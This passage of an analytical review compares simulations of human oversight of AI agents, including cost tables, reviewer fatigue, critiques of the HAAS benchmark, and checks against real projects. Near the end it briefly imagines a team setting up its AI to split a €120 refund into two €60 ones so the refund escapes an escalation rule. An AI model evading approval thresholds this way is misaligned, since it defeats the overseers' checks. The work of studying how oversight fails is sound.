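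It would be clearer to set the limits before the runs, discard policies that break them too often, and compare the cost of the rest. The organisation would still have to decide what "too often" means. A policy that fails in nearly half its runs would be hard to defend for work that can injure someone.

### Fifty false alarms for one missed action

Turan makes the value judgement explicit by giving each kind of error a cost:

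| The action is | AI acts without asking | AI's action goes to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| In need of approval | 5 | 0 |
| One to block | 50 | 1 |

With these penalties, the policy with the best score escalates almost everything. If p is the chance that an action should be blocked, letting the AI act carries an average penalty of 50p, while escalating carries a penalty of 1 whether or not the action is safe. Escalating is therefore better whenever p is above 1/50, or 2%, and the filter rates few of Turan's deliberately difficult actions as that safe. If the penalty for a missed action were only ten times that for a false alarm, the threshold would be 10%, and the AI could do more alone. Turan says that the ratio of 50 to 1 is a chosen value and that a less extreme one would change the result.

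In the same paper, a different policy wins when the score is the share of dangerous actions that get through. The safest policy by this score escalates 64–72% of actions, depending on the reviewer's capacity. The score leaves out false alarms and counts an action that only needed approval the same as one that nobody should ever allow.

The calculation with the cost table also assumes that the reviewer always decides correctly, whereas the other uses Turan's tiring reviewer. With a reviewer who never errs, escalating all 125 actions totals 73 points, from 42 safe actions and 31 that the reviewer blocks. If the same cost table is applied to a reviewer who has a capacity of 25 and misses 52% of the danger, as in the even queue worked out earlier, the total is about 990. Both totals use the same value judgements, so the increase comes entirely from the assumption about fatigue.

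An organisation can estimate part of such a ratio. In the complaints office, a six-minute review costs €5 and a mistake costs €200, so the ratio is 40 to 1. But the €200 depends on whose losses the office counts, because a wrongly refused refund may save the company money while costing the customer a month's rent.

### Scoring a policy on its own goal

A comparison can favour one policy if the score is the quantity that this policy was designed to maximise. The "synthetic governance laboratory" that Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, uses to compare ways of delegating decisions to an AI has this problem. It simulates an investor who receives one recommendation from an AI and another from an established reference process. The policy under test chooses a weight α between 0 and 1:

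decision = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

Dixon's own policy chooses the weight that maximises a "governance utility", defined as the expected return minus penalties for risk, for relying on the AI when the evidence is uncertain, for departing from the reference and for intervening. The five rival policies follow simpler rules, such as trusting the AI when its stated confidence is high enough. Dixon then scores all six on a common governance utility, which rewards the value the AI adds and penalises switching, intervention and reliance on the AI under uncertainty. The two definitions differ slightly in wording but express essentially the same goal, and Dixon's policy is the only one of the six built to pursue it.

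Dixon also ranked the policies by Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of investment return relative to how much the return fluctuates. The ranks below are averages over four levels of AI quality, and 1 is best.

| Policy | Rank by governance utility | Rank by Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Dixon's policy | 1.25 | 3.00 |
| Rules modelled on US guidance for banks | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls decisions towards the reference | 2.50 | 3.25 |
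| Confidence threshold | 4.25 | 3.00 |
| AI's past reliability only | 5.25 | 3.50 |
| Fixed weight | 5.25 | 4.25 |

Dixon's policy is well ahead on governance utility but ties on Sharpe ratio with the confidence threshold, one of the simplest rules. The overall ranking averages the two, so half of it comes from the score that favours Dixon's policy.

Dixon's policy was still not certain to win, because it finds its weights by an approximate calculation, and it lost narrowly to Bayesian shrinkage when the AI was persistently poor. It also did well on a measure other than its own utility. In 500 simulated runs with an AI whose reliability collapsed, it earned 5.6% a year on average, while following the AI alone lost 2.5%. But the reference process without any AI earned 5.3%, so most of the benefit came from ignoring the AI. When the AI was excellent, Dixon's policy earned 6.1%, while following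 the AI alone earned 8.9%.

Dixon describes the penalty weights as managerial choices about risk appetite. On historical market data with a reliable AI, raising the penalty for uncertain evidence from 0.5 to 2.5 cut the average weight on the AI from 75% to 54%. The Sharpe ratio fell from 0.63 to 0.39, compared with 1.56 for the AI alone. A cautious institution might accept the lower ratio, but it should see the figure before setting the penalty. The comparison with rival rules would also be fairer if each rule's settings, such as the confidence threshold, were chosen to maximise the same utility.

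### Thirty seeds and a tiny p-value

Pelechano and colleagues report one statistical test, which compares the regret of AI-only with that of the learner without rules. AI-only had lower regret in all 30 matched pairs of runs, in both software and manufacturing. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this extreme if there were really no difference, was below 0.001.

If the two strategies were equally good, each seed would be equally likely to favour either one. The chance that all 30 seeds would favour the same strategy is 2/2³⁰, or about one in 537 million. Eleven seeds all favouring the same strategy would have been enough to bring the p-value below 0.001.

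The inputs make the simulated AI a better worker than the person, so the two cannot be equal. AI-only is also one of the two reference points for regret, so it can have regret only on tasks where the person would have earned more.

Pelechano and colleagues also report an effect size of 0.87 and call it large. This statistic measures how consistently one side wins. With 30 pairs, its maximum is 0.87, and AI-only would have scored the same if it had won every pair by a tiny margin. The actual regrets in software, 4.1 against 10.7, are more informative. The researchers say that the test supports the stability of the simulation and is not evidence about real organisations. They also chose a single comparison in advance, which avoids the temptation to run many tests and report only those that look significant.

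White, Rassweiler and colleagues (2014), in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, object to such tests in general. A modeller can make almost any built-in difference significant by running the model more times, and already knows that the two versions differ, because they contain different instructions. Their main example is a model of a rocky reef that its makers ran with three rules for how lobsters feed on sea urchins. With about 24,000 runs, the p-value was around one in a quadrillion, but the makers looked at the results and concluded that the feeding rule hardly mattered.

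The same could happen with oversight policies. In software, light governance costs €0.99 more per feature than no governance. If this difference varied between seeds with a standard deviation of €5, the p-value would fall from about 0.29 with 30 seeds to about 0.05 with 100 and below 0.001 with 400, even though the average difference would still be €0.99.

White and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand how large a difference must be to matter, then reporting the size of the difference found. For instance, a software firm might decide not to change its rules for a difference of less than €10 per feature.

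Modellers still need enough runs for a stable average. *When is Enough Enough?* (Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman, 2026) proposes starting with at least 30 runs and adding one at a time. At each step the modeller divides the variance by the mean, and stops once this ratio has changed by less than a preset threshold for a preset number of runs. Waiting for the variance to settle is sensible, but the ratio depends on the unit. It is 100 times as large for costs in cents as for the same costs in euros, so the same threshold could require many more runs. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean would avoid this.

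Changing the seed changes only a simulation's random draws. In *HAAS*, these barely affect some results. For example, the middle half of the AI-only runs in software differed by about 0.01 hours per cycle. All those runs use a base fatigue rate of 0.07 per hour for the worker, so the narrow spread doesn't show how far off the result would be if that rate were wrong.

### One factory, two answers

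*HAAS* contains a conflict that shows how little a narrow spread can guarantee. Pelechano and colleagues report the standard scenarios in two sets of runs, with the same learner, the same eight cycles and the same moderate rules:

| | No rules | Moderate rules | Effect of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, 30 seeds | €147 | €151 | +€4 |
| Manufacturing, 10 seeds | €170 | €151 | −€19 |
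| Software, 30 seeds | €161 | €185 | +€23 |
| Software, 10 seeds | €196 | €198 | +€2 |

A factory manager would conclude from the first row that moderate governance costs a little, but from the second that it saves 11%.

The smaller number of seeds does not explain the gap. In another set of ten-seed runs, which compared the governance levels across scenarios, having no rules in the software scenario cost €162, almost the same as with 30 seeds. Strong governance in manufacturing cost €139 with either number of seeds. These runs match the main results well, although the paper notes that they have a separate design and need not match exactly. The paper does not explain why the other ten-seed runs differ from the main results.

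Random variation cannot explain the gap either. With 30 seeds, the middle half of the manufacturing runs without rules took between 24.58 and 24.94 hours per cycle. The test that switched off one component at a time used ten seeds and gives the same €170 without rules, but those runs averaged 27.00 hours. If the runs roughly follow a bell curve, an average of ten should almost never differ from the 30-seed average by even half an hour, and this one differs by more than two hours. The simulated worker was also more tired in the ten-seed runs, at 0.999 instead of 0.926.

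Something other than the seeds must therefore have differed, perhaps a default setting or the version of the program. That difference changed the cost without rules by €23, more than five times the €4 effect of the rules in the 30-seed runs. Results also conflict in other scenarios. In Deadline Crunch, no governance was the cheapest of the five levels in one set of ten-seed runs, at €177. In another set, it cost €255, compared with €217 for moderate governance.

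Pelechano and colleagues plan to make their data public once a journal accepts the paper, which may let others trace the cause. Until then, we don't know whether moderate governance helps or hurts in manufacturing, even inside the simulation. An organisation that commissions a simulation should ask for the complete settings of every run and have someone else reproduce the main result from them.

### Changing one assumption, then two

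Sensitivity analysis would normally show how much a setting matters. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) distinguishes several forms. A local analysis examines the model around a single set of values. A one-at-a-time analysis varies each parameter across its whole range while holding the others fixed. A global analysis covers the full range of all the parameters, and some global methods divide the variation in the output among the individual parameters and their interactions. Two parameters interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other.

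The complaints office shows what one-at-a-time analysis can miss. The table gives the weekly cost of checking all 100 drafts, followed by the cost of checking only 40, for three fatigue rates and three prices of a mistake:

| Loss of attention per draft | Mistake costs €100 | Mistake costs €200 | Mistake costs €500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | €695 / **€508** | €890 / **€816** | **€1,475** / €1,740 |
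| 2 points | €790 / **€536** | €1,080 / **€872** | €1,950 / **€1,880** |
| 4 points | €980 / **€592** | €1,460 / **€984** | €2,900 / **€2,160** |

The original assumptions are in the middle. The selective policy remains cheaper if only the fatigue rate changes (moving up or down) or only the cost of a mistake changes (moving left or right). Changing both can reverse the result. If reviewers tire half as fast as assumed and mistakes cost €500, checking everything is cheaper by €265 a week. An analyst who changed only one assumption at a time would miss this and call the selective policy robust.

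The reason is simple. Checking everything costs €300 more in review time. If attention falls by d points per draft, the selective policy lets through 1.8 − 0.67d more mistakes a week. Checking everything is worthwhile when those extra mistakes cost more than €300:

(1.8 − 0.67d) × cost of a mistake > €300

The break-even price is about €265 at one point per draft and about €650 at two. Above roughly 2.7 points, checking everything lets more mistakes through than the selective policy, so it isn't justified at any price.

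The range of rates tested matters as much as the method. The mammogram readers lost an average of 0.12 points per reading, far below the lowest rate in the table. At that rate, and with the original €200, checking everything costs €723 and the selective policy costs €767. A modeller who tested only rates from one to four points would miss this reversal, although 0.12 is the only rate here based on measurements of people.

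*HAAS* has had far too little testing of this kind for the number of assumptions it makes. Pelechano and colleagues say that changing the task-affinity weights by 30% did not change the direction of the governance effects. However, the section they cite for this has results for different rewards, but none for different affinity weights. The check would also be a weak test of the main results, because the learner uses the five task ratings directly and the affinity score may influence only its early cycles.

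The paper does not report varying the human-state parameters. It switches off fatigue, trust and deskilling one at a time, which shows whether each rule matters but not what happens if the fatigue rate is 0.04 or 0.10 instead of 0.07. It also does not switch off two rules together, although a tired worker who also distrusts the AI might behave quite differently from one who is only tired or only distrustful.

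The descriptions of fatigue, trust and deskilling contain 12 numbers. Trying a low, middle and high value for each, one at a time, takes 25 settings, or 750 runs with 30 seeds per setting. A full test of every combination takes 531,441 settings, or about 16 million runs for each policy. A practical compromise is to find the four or so most influential numbers first, then test every combination of those. For four numbers, this takes 81 settings, or 2,430 runs per policy.

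Few modellers test their assumptions this thoroughly. Borgonovo, Pangallo and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity analysis of agent-based models*, cite a survey of food supply-chain simulations in which 28% of papers had no sensitivity analysis, 68% had a basic one and 4% had a more systematic one. They found that most modellers who do test their assumptions vary one pre-selected parameter at a time and do not vary the model's rules.

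Borgonovo and colleagues varied rules and numbers together in a version of the garbage can model of organisational choice. The most influential element was a rule, so an analysis that varied only the numbers would have missed it. They also found interactions that changed what a manager could learn from the model.

The supervision rule in *HAAS* is the rule most worth changing. An alternative would give the supervisor a chance of catching each mistake and add the cost of each missed mistake to the total. This change could end AI-only's lead on cost, and adjusting the existing fatigue, trust or skill parameters cannot reproduce it.

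## How far such simulations have been checked against real organisations

Varying a simulation's assumptions shows which ones affect its results, but checking whether they are right requires evidence from outside the program. Researchers at Stanford University began collecting such evidence in the 1990s for the Virtual Design Team, a simulation of engineering projects. It contains no AI agents, but its makers gave project managers forecasts before the outcomes were known and later reported what happened.

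*Design Your Project Organization as Engineers Design Bridges* (Levitt and Kunz, 2002) describes a simulation in which each engineer receives tasks, questions from colleagues on connected tasks, and rework when a connected task fails. An engineer who meets a problem they cannot solve asks their supervisor, and the request joins a queue with the supervisor's other work. If the supervisor is too busy to answer in time, the engineer decides alone, which makes later errors more likely. An AI agent's requests for approval also compete with the rest of a manager's work, but *HAAS* has no such queue.

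### From working code to a correct forecast

The most basic check is verification, which means testing whether the code does what it was designed to do. In *A Trajectory for Validating Computational Emulation Models of Organizations*, Thomsen, Levitt and colleagues (1999) began by verifying the Virtual Team Alliance, a later version of the Stanford program that includes disagreement about goals. They built toy organisations small enough to compare with theory by hand. In one test, they raised the disagreement between managers and subordinates from extremely low to extremely high. In theory, managers should then keep more decisions for themselves, and the simulated managers did.

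That result is weak evidence about real managers, because both the rule and the expected answer came from theory. Verification can still reveal many errors, such as the mismatch in *HAAS* between the AI's reported cost and the cost implied by its hours and prices.

The next check is replication, in which someone else tries to get the same result. For each of two projects, Thomsen and colleagues had two people build separate models. The models differed in detail but led to the same conclusions, which is reassuring because modellers have to make judgements, such as how complex a task is. A harder test, which modellers call "docking", compares two separately designed programs. Thomsen and colleagues cite Axtell and colleagues (1996) for the idea and proposed to try it with OrgCon, a program that applies rules from organisation theory, but they report no result. Agreement between the programs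 would also have been weaker evidence than it might seem, because both rest on the same theory and could share its mistakes.

To calibrate its model, the Stanford team measured disagreement on Norne, a subsea design project, by asking participants to sort cards bearing six project goals by priority. The leader of the piping work put safety first and the project manager put duration first. The differences between their rankings add up to 4, whereas a complete reversal would score 18. The method is simple enough for any office to copy, although participants had trouble recalling past projects.

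The team then adjusted other settings until the program reproduced Norne's known outcome. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome biases this kind of test. Another problem is that models that differ in every other way can fit the same record.

Suppose the complaints office knows only that its reviewer, who checks all 100 drafts, misses 2.9 mistakes a week. The model in which attention starts at 90% and falls by two points per draft fits this record, but a model in which the reviewer catches 71% of mistakes all day fits it equally well. If the office switches to checking only 40 drafts, the first model predicts 3.4 missed mistakes a week and the second predicts 4.3. The expected saving is €208 a week under the first model and €16 under the second. If a mistake cost €250 instead of €200, the switch would save money under the first model and lose money under the second.

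A second known pattern can distinguish the two models. In the first, the reviewer catches 90% of mistakes in the first draft of the day and 52% in the last, while in the second the reviewer catches 71% throughout. An office that recorded when the reviewer missed each mistake could reject one of the models. A model that reproduces several patterns at once therefore deserves more confidence than one tuned to match a single total.

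The Stanford team also asked the Norne manager what would have happened under different conditions, and compared the answers with the program's predictions. The two were statistically consistent, but the manager's answers were opinions rather than observed outcomes. In the simulation, the project also cost about 5–10% less when its members disagreed slightly more, but nobody can now check whether the real project would have.

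### How much checking is enough

Thomsen and colleagues, citing Burton and Obel (1995), argue that the right tests for a model depend on its purpose, and they treat validity as a matter of degree. Turan's simulated reviewer, who gets tired, is an example. If the purpose is to show that extra checking *can* let more danger through, an invented fatigue curve is enough. A more elaborate reviewer would only make the argument harder to follow.

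Choosing a policy for a real office is a different purpose, and it requires the model to get the effect of *changing* the policy right. The model can do this even if its totals are wrong. If both policies let through two more mistakes a week than it predicts, their ranking by cost stays the same. But the effect of a change is harder to check, because the office's records usually cover only its current policy. The two complaints models, for example, make identical predictions for those records but lead to different decisions.

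Forecasting an outcome is a better test of a simulation than reproducing a past one, because nobody can adjust the settings to fit an outcome that has not happened yet. Forecasting what will happen after a change is an even better test.

### A rocket, a chip and a valve

The Virtual Design Team's best-known forecast concerned the Lockheed Launch Vehicle in the mid-1990s. The company was adapting a missile launcher for commercial satellites. According to Levitt and Kunz, who do not name the company, the Navy had allowed five to seven years for each new version, while commercial customers wanted delivery in one year. Three months into the project, the researchers modelled the two largest of its five development teams.

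| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| No problems in the structures team | None occurred |
| Launch about four months late because of the avionics team, which handled the electronics | Launch four months late, within days of the forecast date |
| A backlog, at times of more than 50 working days, in the group supporting an outside supplier of cable harnesses | The backlog appeared when and where the program had predicted |
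| A severe risk of faults in the cable harnesses | The rocket veered off course and safety officers destroyed it; an overheated cable was one of the causes |

The researchers had recommended enlarging the cable group from three engineers to five and giving it more skilled people. The managers declined, which was reasonable because the method was untested. Their decision also made the forecast easier to judge, because the project went ahead as modelled.

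The delay is the strongest evidence here, because the program forecast a specific length of time that could have been wrong. The lack of trouble in the structures team also supports the program, since one that predicted trouble everywhere would have been right about avionics too. Still, a project shortened from at least five years to one was always likely to be late, and a single rocket project cannot show how often the program would be right.

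The crash is weaker evidence for the model. Thomsen and colleagues report two failures. The cable overheated 80 seconds after lift-off, and at 127 seconds an electrical fault disabled the unit that measured the rocket's motion. They count both as support for the model because, they say, it had predicted severe backlogs in both the cable group and the group responsible for the flight boxes. Levitt and Kunz mention only the cable failure and report no such forecast for the flight boxes. The model also contained no physics. It predicted overworked people and missed communication, which could lead to many different faults or to none.

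A second forecast tested a plan that the managers did change. In January 1998 a start-up, which Levitt and Kunz call Somersault, needed a custom chip for a handheld organiser by the third week of May. Chips of this complexity typically took more than eight months. The project team thought it could finish by the end of May, but the simulation disagreed:

| Plan | Completion date |
|---|---|
| Original plan | Forecast: mid-September |
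| Three more full-time staff | Forecast: early August |
| Also moving some tasks and hiring outside specialists to check the design | Forecast: mid-July |
| Extra staff, outside specialists and a slower, simpler chip | Forecast: third week of May |
| What the company did | Actual: second week of May |

The last forecast was close, but this is weaker evidence of the simulation's accuracy than it seems. Nobody carried out the original plan, so the September date may have been far too pessimistic. If the team's own estimate was right, the team could have finished in May without the extra staff. People also work towards a deadline, which can make them more likely to meet it.

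Simplifying the chip saved the most time, about two months in the simulation. The idea came from a discussion the consultant started once there were no more organisational changes to try. The simulation may have been most useful here for convincing the managers that they had a problem, and it could have done that even if its September date had been wrong by weeks.

On a third project, which developed the A2100 pyrovalve, the simulation identified several risks in advance. The manager changed the engineering process to reduce them, and the predicted problems did not occur. Thomsen and colleagues take this as evidence that the program is useful to practitioners. The case shows that a manager was willing to act on the results, but the problems might not have occurred even without the changes, and the project had no comparison group. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge that statistical evidence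 would require a series of projects with interventions alongside similar ones without them.

Any simulation of oversight would be hard to check once people act on its warnings. Suppose a program warns that a reviewer will be overloaded by March, and the company hires a second reviewer in February. If March is calm, the company can't tell whether the hire prevented the overload or the warning was a false alarm. In the rocket case, nobody acted on the forecast, so the outcome showed whether the forecast was right but not whether following the advice would have helped.

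Levitt and Kunz report that companies had used the method commercially on more than 100 projects and programmes. That shows demand, but they describe only a few outcomes in detail, and developers are more likely to write about their successes. A list of every forecast, with the date it was made and the result, would be much better evidence.

The record also covers a limited kind of work. *Simulating Project Work Processes and Organizations* states that the first two versions assumed that everyone shared the same goals and did complex but routine engineering design in an organisation with a fixed structure. Levitt and Kunz make no claims for novel research, for projects with serious conflicts of goals or culture, or for service work in which an early diagnosis determines what happens next. The complaints office does this last kind of work, because a letter about a missing parcel may turn out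 to be a billing dispute or a fraud case, and each is handled differently.

### Operators who supervise several vehicles

Simulations of people who supervise unmanned vehicles are closer to AI oversight, because the machines do most of the work and a person steps in when needed. They also test the human part of the model more directly. *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) used a discrete-event simulation, which jumps between events such as a vehicle requesting help or an operator finishing a task.

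In a simple version of such a model, a vehicle waits only while the operator is dealing with another one. Real operators also lose time noticing requests and switching their attention. Donmez and colleagues had 74 people supervise a mixed group of simulated vehicles, and compared this extra delay with *utilisation*, the share of time the operator was busy. Busier operators left vehicles waiting longer.

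When the researchers put the measured relation into their simulation, it reproduced the experimental data more accurately and gave more accurate predictions for other combinations of vehicles.

The second improvement matters more for an oversight policy because a human parameter measured in one arrangement helped to predict performance in another. A manager needs this kind of prediction when the records cover only the current policy. Turan's fatigue curve and the human-state equations in *HAAS* have not passed a test of this kind.

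The same delay could matter a great deal in an office. If an AI agent stops for approval 60 times a day and a busy reviewer takes an average of four minutes to notice each request, the agent loses four hours a day on top of the time the reviewer spends reading. A simulation that counts only reading time would make a policy with many approvals look much faster than it is. It would also miss an advantage of hiring a second reviewer, who would make the first one less busy and so quicker to respond.

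Even a more accurate prediction may rank policies wrongly if its remaining error is large compared with the difference between them. A simulation that is off by 20% will probably still rank two policies correctly if one doubles the waiting time, but it may not if they differ by only 5%. The people in this experiment were handling simulated vehicles, so the model has passed a test against human behaviour in a laboratory, but not against a working organisation.

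Simulations with more operators are harder to check. Mekdeci and Cummings (2009), in *Modeling multiple human operators in the supervisory control of heterogeneous unmanned vehicles*, tested four combinations of team structure and frequency of outside events. Their model reproduced the observed results for all four within a 95% confidence interval, but they concluded that they needed more data before anyone could have confidence in its predictions.

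Their caution is justified because a poor model's prediction can fall inside a wide confidence interval, and intervals are wide when an experiment has few participants or when participants behave very differently from one another. Reporting the size of the error would be more informative. A model whose predictions are always within 3% of the observed result is useful even if some of them fall outside a narrow interval.

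### *HAAS* on the same scale

Pelechano and colleagues have done much less of this checking, as one would expect for a benchmark published in May 2026. The table compares their paper with the published record of the Stanford programs.

| Check | Stanford programs | *HAAS* |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code do what its authors intended? | Toy cases agreed with theory | Reported AI costs do not match hours and prices |
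| Does someone else get the same result? | Two modellers reached the same conclusions on two projects | No outside replication reported, and two sets of the team's own runs conflict |
| Do the human inputs come from data? | Partly, for example from the goal-ranking cards | No, the team chose plausible defaults |
| Does the model reproduce a known real outcome? | Yes, on Norne, after adjustment | Not reported |
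| Has it predicted a real outcome in advance? | Yes, on a few projects | Not reported |
| Has anyone tested its advice against a comparison group? | No | Not reported |

*HAAS* tests only the AI part of its simulation against anything outside its own equations. In the main benchmark, a formula generates the quality of the AI's work. The software can instead send the work to a live language model, and Pelechano and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, run through the Groq service, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They report that the ranking of strategies, the effect of governance on fatigue and the trade-offs between allocation and quality persisted, although quality was about 0.05 to 0.06 lower.

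This is a sensible check, and it could have failed. For example, if the live models had been much worse than the formula at ambiguous work, the strategies that gave them such work would have dropped in the ranking. But the evidence is thin. Pelechano and colleagues say in their discussion of limitations that the experiments "confirmed" the main comparisons, yet in their plans for future work they call the same results preliminary and mention that they used a single seed. They also do not explain how they graded the live models' work, which matters because the result is a quality score.

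The drop in quality from the formula to the live models is larger than the 0.044 drop in average software quality from no governance to moderate governance. If the live models lowered the quality of every strategy by the same amount, the ranking would not change, but if they did worse mainly on the tasks that moderate governance takes away from the AI, the quality penalty for moderate governance could shrink or disappear. Results for each type of task would settle this, but the paper gives only the overall range.

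The check also tested only the AI half of the team, which is the easier half to test. It replaced the AI's formula with a live model, but the same equations still determined how fast the simulated person tired, when they lost trust and how much skill they kept. A live model can affect the person's state only indirectly, for example by making more errors or changing which collaboration mode the program picks. The finding that governance had the same effect on fatigue therefore provides no evidence about real fatigue.

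Both live models are now old and were small or inexpensive when they came out. An organisation could repeat the check at little cost with the model it uses. This would be a good first step, but it would not test the oversight policy.

Pelechano and colleagues say that neither the oversight rules nor the five task ratings have been validated in the field. Before using the ratings in an unfamiliar kind of work, they would want experts to assess them, or a statistical test of whether the five properties are distinct. They propose to estimate the human parameters from task logs and NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task feels.

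That plan works better for fatigue than for supervision. A questionnaire can show that reviewers feel overloaded, but people can feel fine and still miss mistakes. To find out how many they miss, the organisation needs drafts with known mistakes.

Anyone who compares *HAAS* with real records will also have to decide how long a cycle is. Pelechano and colleagues describe eight cycles as two quarters of weekly sprints, but eight weeks is about two months. The simulated person takes 42 hours to do one cycle's software work alone, which suggests a week. The choice affects every rate that depends on cycles. For example, the maximum loss of skill in a standard run happens within two months if a cycle is a week, but takes six months if eight cycles cover two quarters, so it would match a real decline about three times slower.

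### What a test of an oversight policy would take

Pelechano and colleagues list field validation among their next steps. The researchers who studied the eye-disease system in Thailand, cited by the National Academies, said that evaluating AI systems in real settings was neither required nor common. A simulation of oversight needs the AI and the reviewer to be tested together in a real setting, because the simulation's recommendation depends on both.

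The complaints office could run a randomised trial. It would record the simulation's forecasts first, then randomly assign some reviewers to check every draft and others to check only the 40 riskier ones. The office could then compare results under the two policies, which was not possible in the chip and valve projects.

The simulation predicts ten hours of review a week under one policy and four under the other, and a few weeks of records would show whether that is roughly right. Its forecast of missed mistakes, 2.9 a week under one policy and 3.4 under the other, would take far longer to test because the difference is small and both numbers vary by chance. If mistakes occur independently and all reviewers are alike, the office would need about 225 reviewer-weeks under each policy, or 23 reviewers for ten weeks, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance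 level.

Few offices can spare 46 people for this test. Planting known mistakes in the drafts would shorten it, provided that someone removed them before the letters went out, but reviewers who met far more mistakes than usual might become more alert. Instead of measuring the total, an office could test the simulation's assumption that its reviewers catch fewer mistakes late in the day. It could do this without changing its policy, and if the assumption is false, the simulation's forecast for the selective policy is wrong.

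## Why a simulated result may not hold in a particular workplace

Suppose the complaints office runs that test and finds that its reviewers do catch fewer mistakes late in the day, and that the simulation describes the office well. The result may still not hold in a second office, where the letters, staff and pay may be different. It may also stop holding in the first office once the new policy changes how people work.

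### Different staff and different tasks

In the complaints office, checking only the 40 escalated drafts is cheaper than checking everything, partly because those drafts contain eight of the ten weekly mistakes. If a second office had the same reviewers, prices and number of mistakes, but only five of the ten were in the drafts it escalated, selective checking would let almost six mistakes through each week and cost €1,370, compared with €1,080 for checking everything. At these prices, selective checking is cheaper only if the 40 drafts contain at least seven of the ten mistakes.

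An organisation needs to measure locally only the parameters that could reverse its decision. In this example, a senior employee could read a random 15 of the 60 letters that the AI sends by itself each week. Over ten weeks, they would expect to find about five serious mistakes in the first office and 12 or 13 in the second.

### When the policy changes behaviour

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised how governments used statistical models to choose policies, an argument economists call the Lucas critique. The models relied on patterns in past data, such as the relation between inflation and unemployment. Lucas pointed out that these patterns came from decisions people had made under the old policy. When the policy changes, people change their expectations and decisions, and the pattern may disappear.

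A reviewer's catch rate can fall when working conditions change. Suppose the complaints office measured a catch rate of 71% when reviewers had time to read 20 drafts a day. It then makes 20 a day a quota and gives the reviewers other work. A reviewer might read the first eight drafts properly and approve the other 12 in bulk. They would then catch 33% of the mistakes, and 6.7 would get through each week instead of 2.9, although the office's records would show that the reviewer had met the quota every day.

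The people whose work goes to the reviewer can adapt too. If the policy requires refunds above €100 to be escalated, a team in a hurry might set up its AI to split a €120 refund into two of €60.

One remedy is to simulate a reviewer who decides how much time to spend on each draft, based on the quota and the consequences of missing a mistake. That requires knowing what reviewers care about, which is hard to measure. A pilot under the new rule is more reliable, provided it lasts long enough for people to discover shortcuts. Approvals a few seconds apart are a warning sign that reviewers aren't reading the drafts carefully.

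### Pay and blame

A reviewer who holds up a letter causes a delay that everyone can see. If they approve a bad one, the customer may complain weeks later, and perhaps nobody will trace the mistake to the approval. When only the delay counts against the reviewer, approving is safer. In an office where one missed mistake can get someone fired, reviewers may instead reject many good letters.

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. A company might then rationally accept occasional failures, delay adopting the better AI, or choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged.

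Rewarding careful review can become more expensive as bad drafts become rarer. Consider an office that pays a reviewer a bonus for every draft that causes no trouble, where careful reading takes effort the reviewer values at €1 and skimming catches nothing. If 10% of drafts are bad and careful reading catches 71% of those, it raises the chance of the bonus by 7.1 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least €14 to justify the effort. If only 1% are bad, the bonus must be about €141, and the office would pay it on nearly every draft to prevent an average loss of €1.42 per draft.

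The office could instead pay reviewers for catching planted mistakes. If it plants a mistake in one draft in 20, a bonus of about €28 for each one caught makes careful reading worthwhile and costs about €1 per draft, however rare real mistakes become. The office would also need to deduct money for rejecting good drafts, or reviewers could earn the bonus by rejecting everything.

Wharton also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people then know where to look.

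### More than one person and one AI

*HAAS* pairs one person with one AI, so nobody in the simulation ever waits for a supervisor who is busy elsewhere. Suppose a production line's requests for approval keep its supervisor busy 30% of the time, at six minutes per request on average. In the simplest queueing model, where requests arrive at random and review times follow an exponential distribution, the average wait is:

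wait = review time × busy share / (1 − busy share)

The average wait is 2.6 minutes when a supervisor covers one line. If the same supervisor covers three such lines, they are busy 90% of the time and the average wait is 54 minutes. A factory that simulated one line and multiplied its total delay by three would miss almost all of the delay across the three lines.

An organisation can record how long each request waits and add a queue to its simulation, as the Virtual Design Team's makers did. But a queue does not represent the need for people who share oversight to agree on what counts as a mistake.

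### Eight tutors over three months

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed people who had to oversee an AI as part of an ordinary job. Eight tutors on a university statistics course oversaw an AI assistant used by 159 students, while also teaching classes and grading exercises. Each tutor read finished, anonymised conversations and commented on the AI's behaviour in at least five a week. The researchers attended 12 weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

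The tutors found some conversations long and tiring to read, but considered the workload manageable overall. A fatigue score would not have measured most of what troubled them. In *HAAS*, two hours of this reading a week would raise fatigue by only 0.14 before any rest.

In the second workshop, all eight participants described the work as repetitive. *HAAS* has a penalty for monotony, but it affects only the learner's reward, not the chance that a bored person misses something.

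The tutors also didn't know whether their comments made any difference. The lecturer wanted to check the comments' quality before they influenced the AI, so the team used them only once, to revise the AI's instructions in week nine. One tutor called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". The tutors missed contact with the students, which for several of them was the point of the job.

The most serious problem in simulating such work is that nobody had decided how the AI should behave. One tutor noticed that their criticism in one conversation contradicted what they wanted in another. Faas and colleagues argue that a better interface cannot solve this, because someone in charge has to choose the standard. Until someone does, there is no way to measure what share of the AI's errors a reviewer catches.

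In week nine the researchers introduced six changes. The tutors most valued a filter for choosing which conversations to read and a page for sharing interesting ones with other tutors, but they remained unsure whether their work mattered. They also used some features in unexpected ways. For example, one tutor reported the AI's errors in particular messages using a tool meant for writing to students.

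The study cannot supply a number for a simulation, because it had only eight participants, who used the new interface for about three weeks, and it did not count the AI mistakes they missed. The questionnaires showed no clear difference in how stimulating the tutors found tutoring and oversight, although the discussions did. An organisation can still use the study to decide what to ask its own reviewers, such as whether they know what happens to their corrections. It could also simulate reviewers who put in less effort when their corrections have no visible effect, and check whether the same policy still ranks first.

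### An AI that improves during the study

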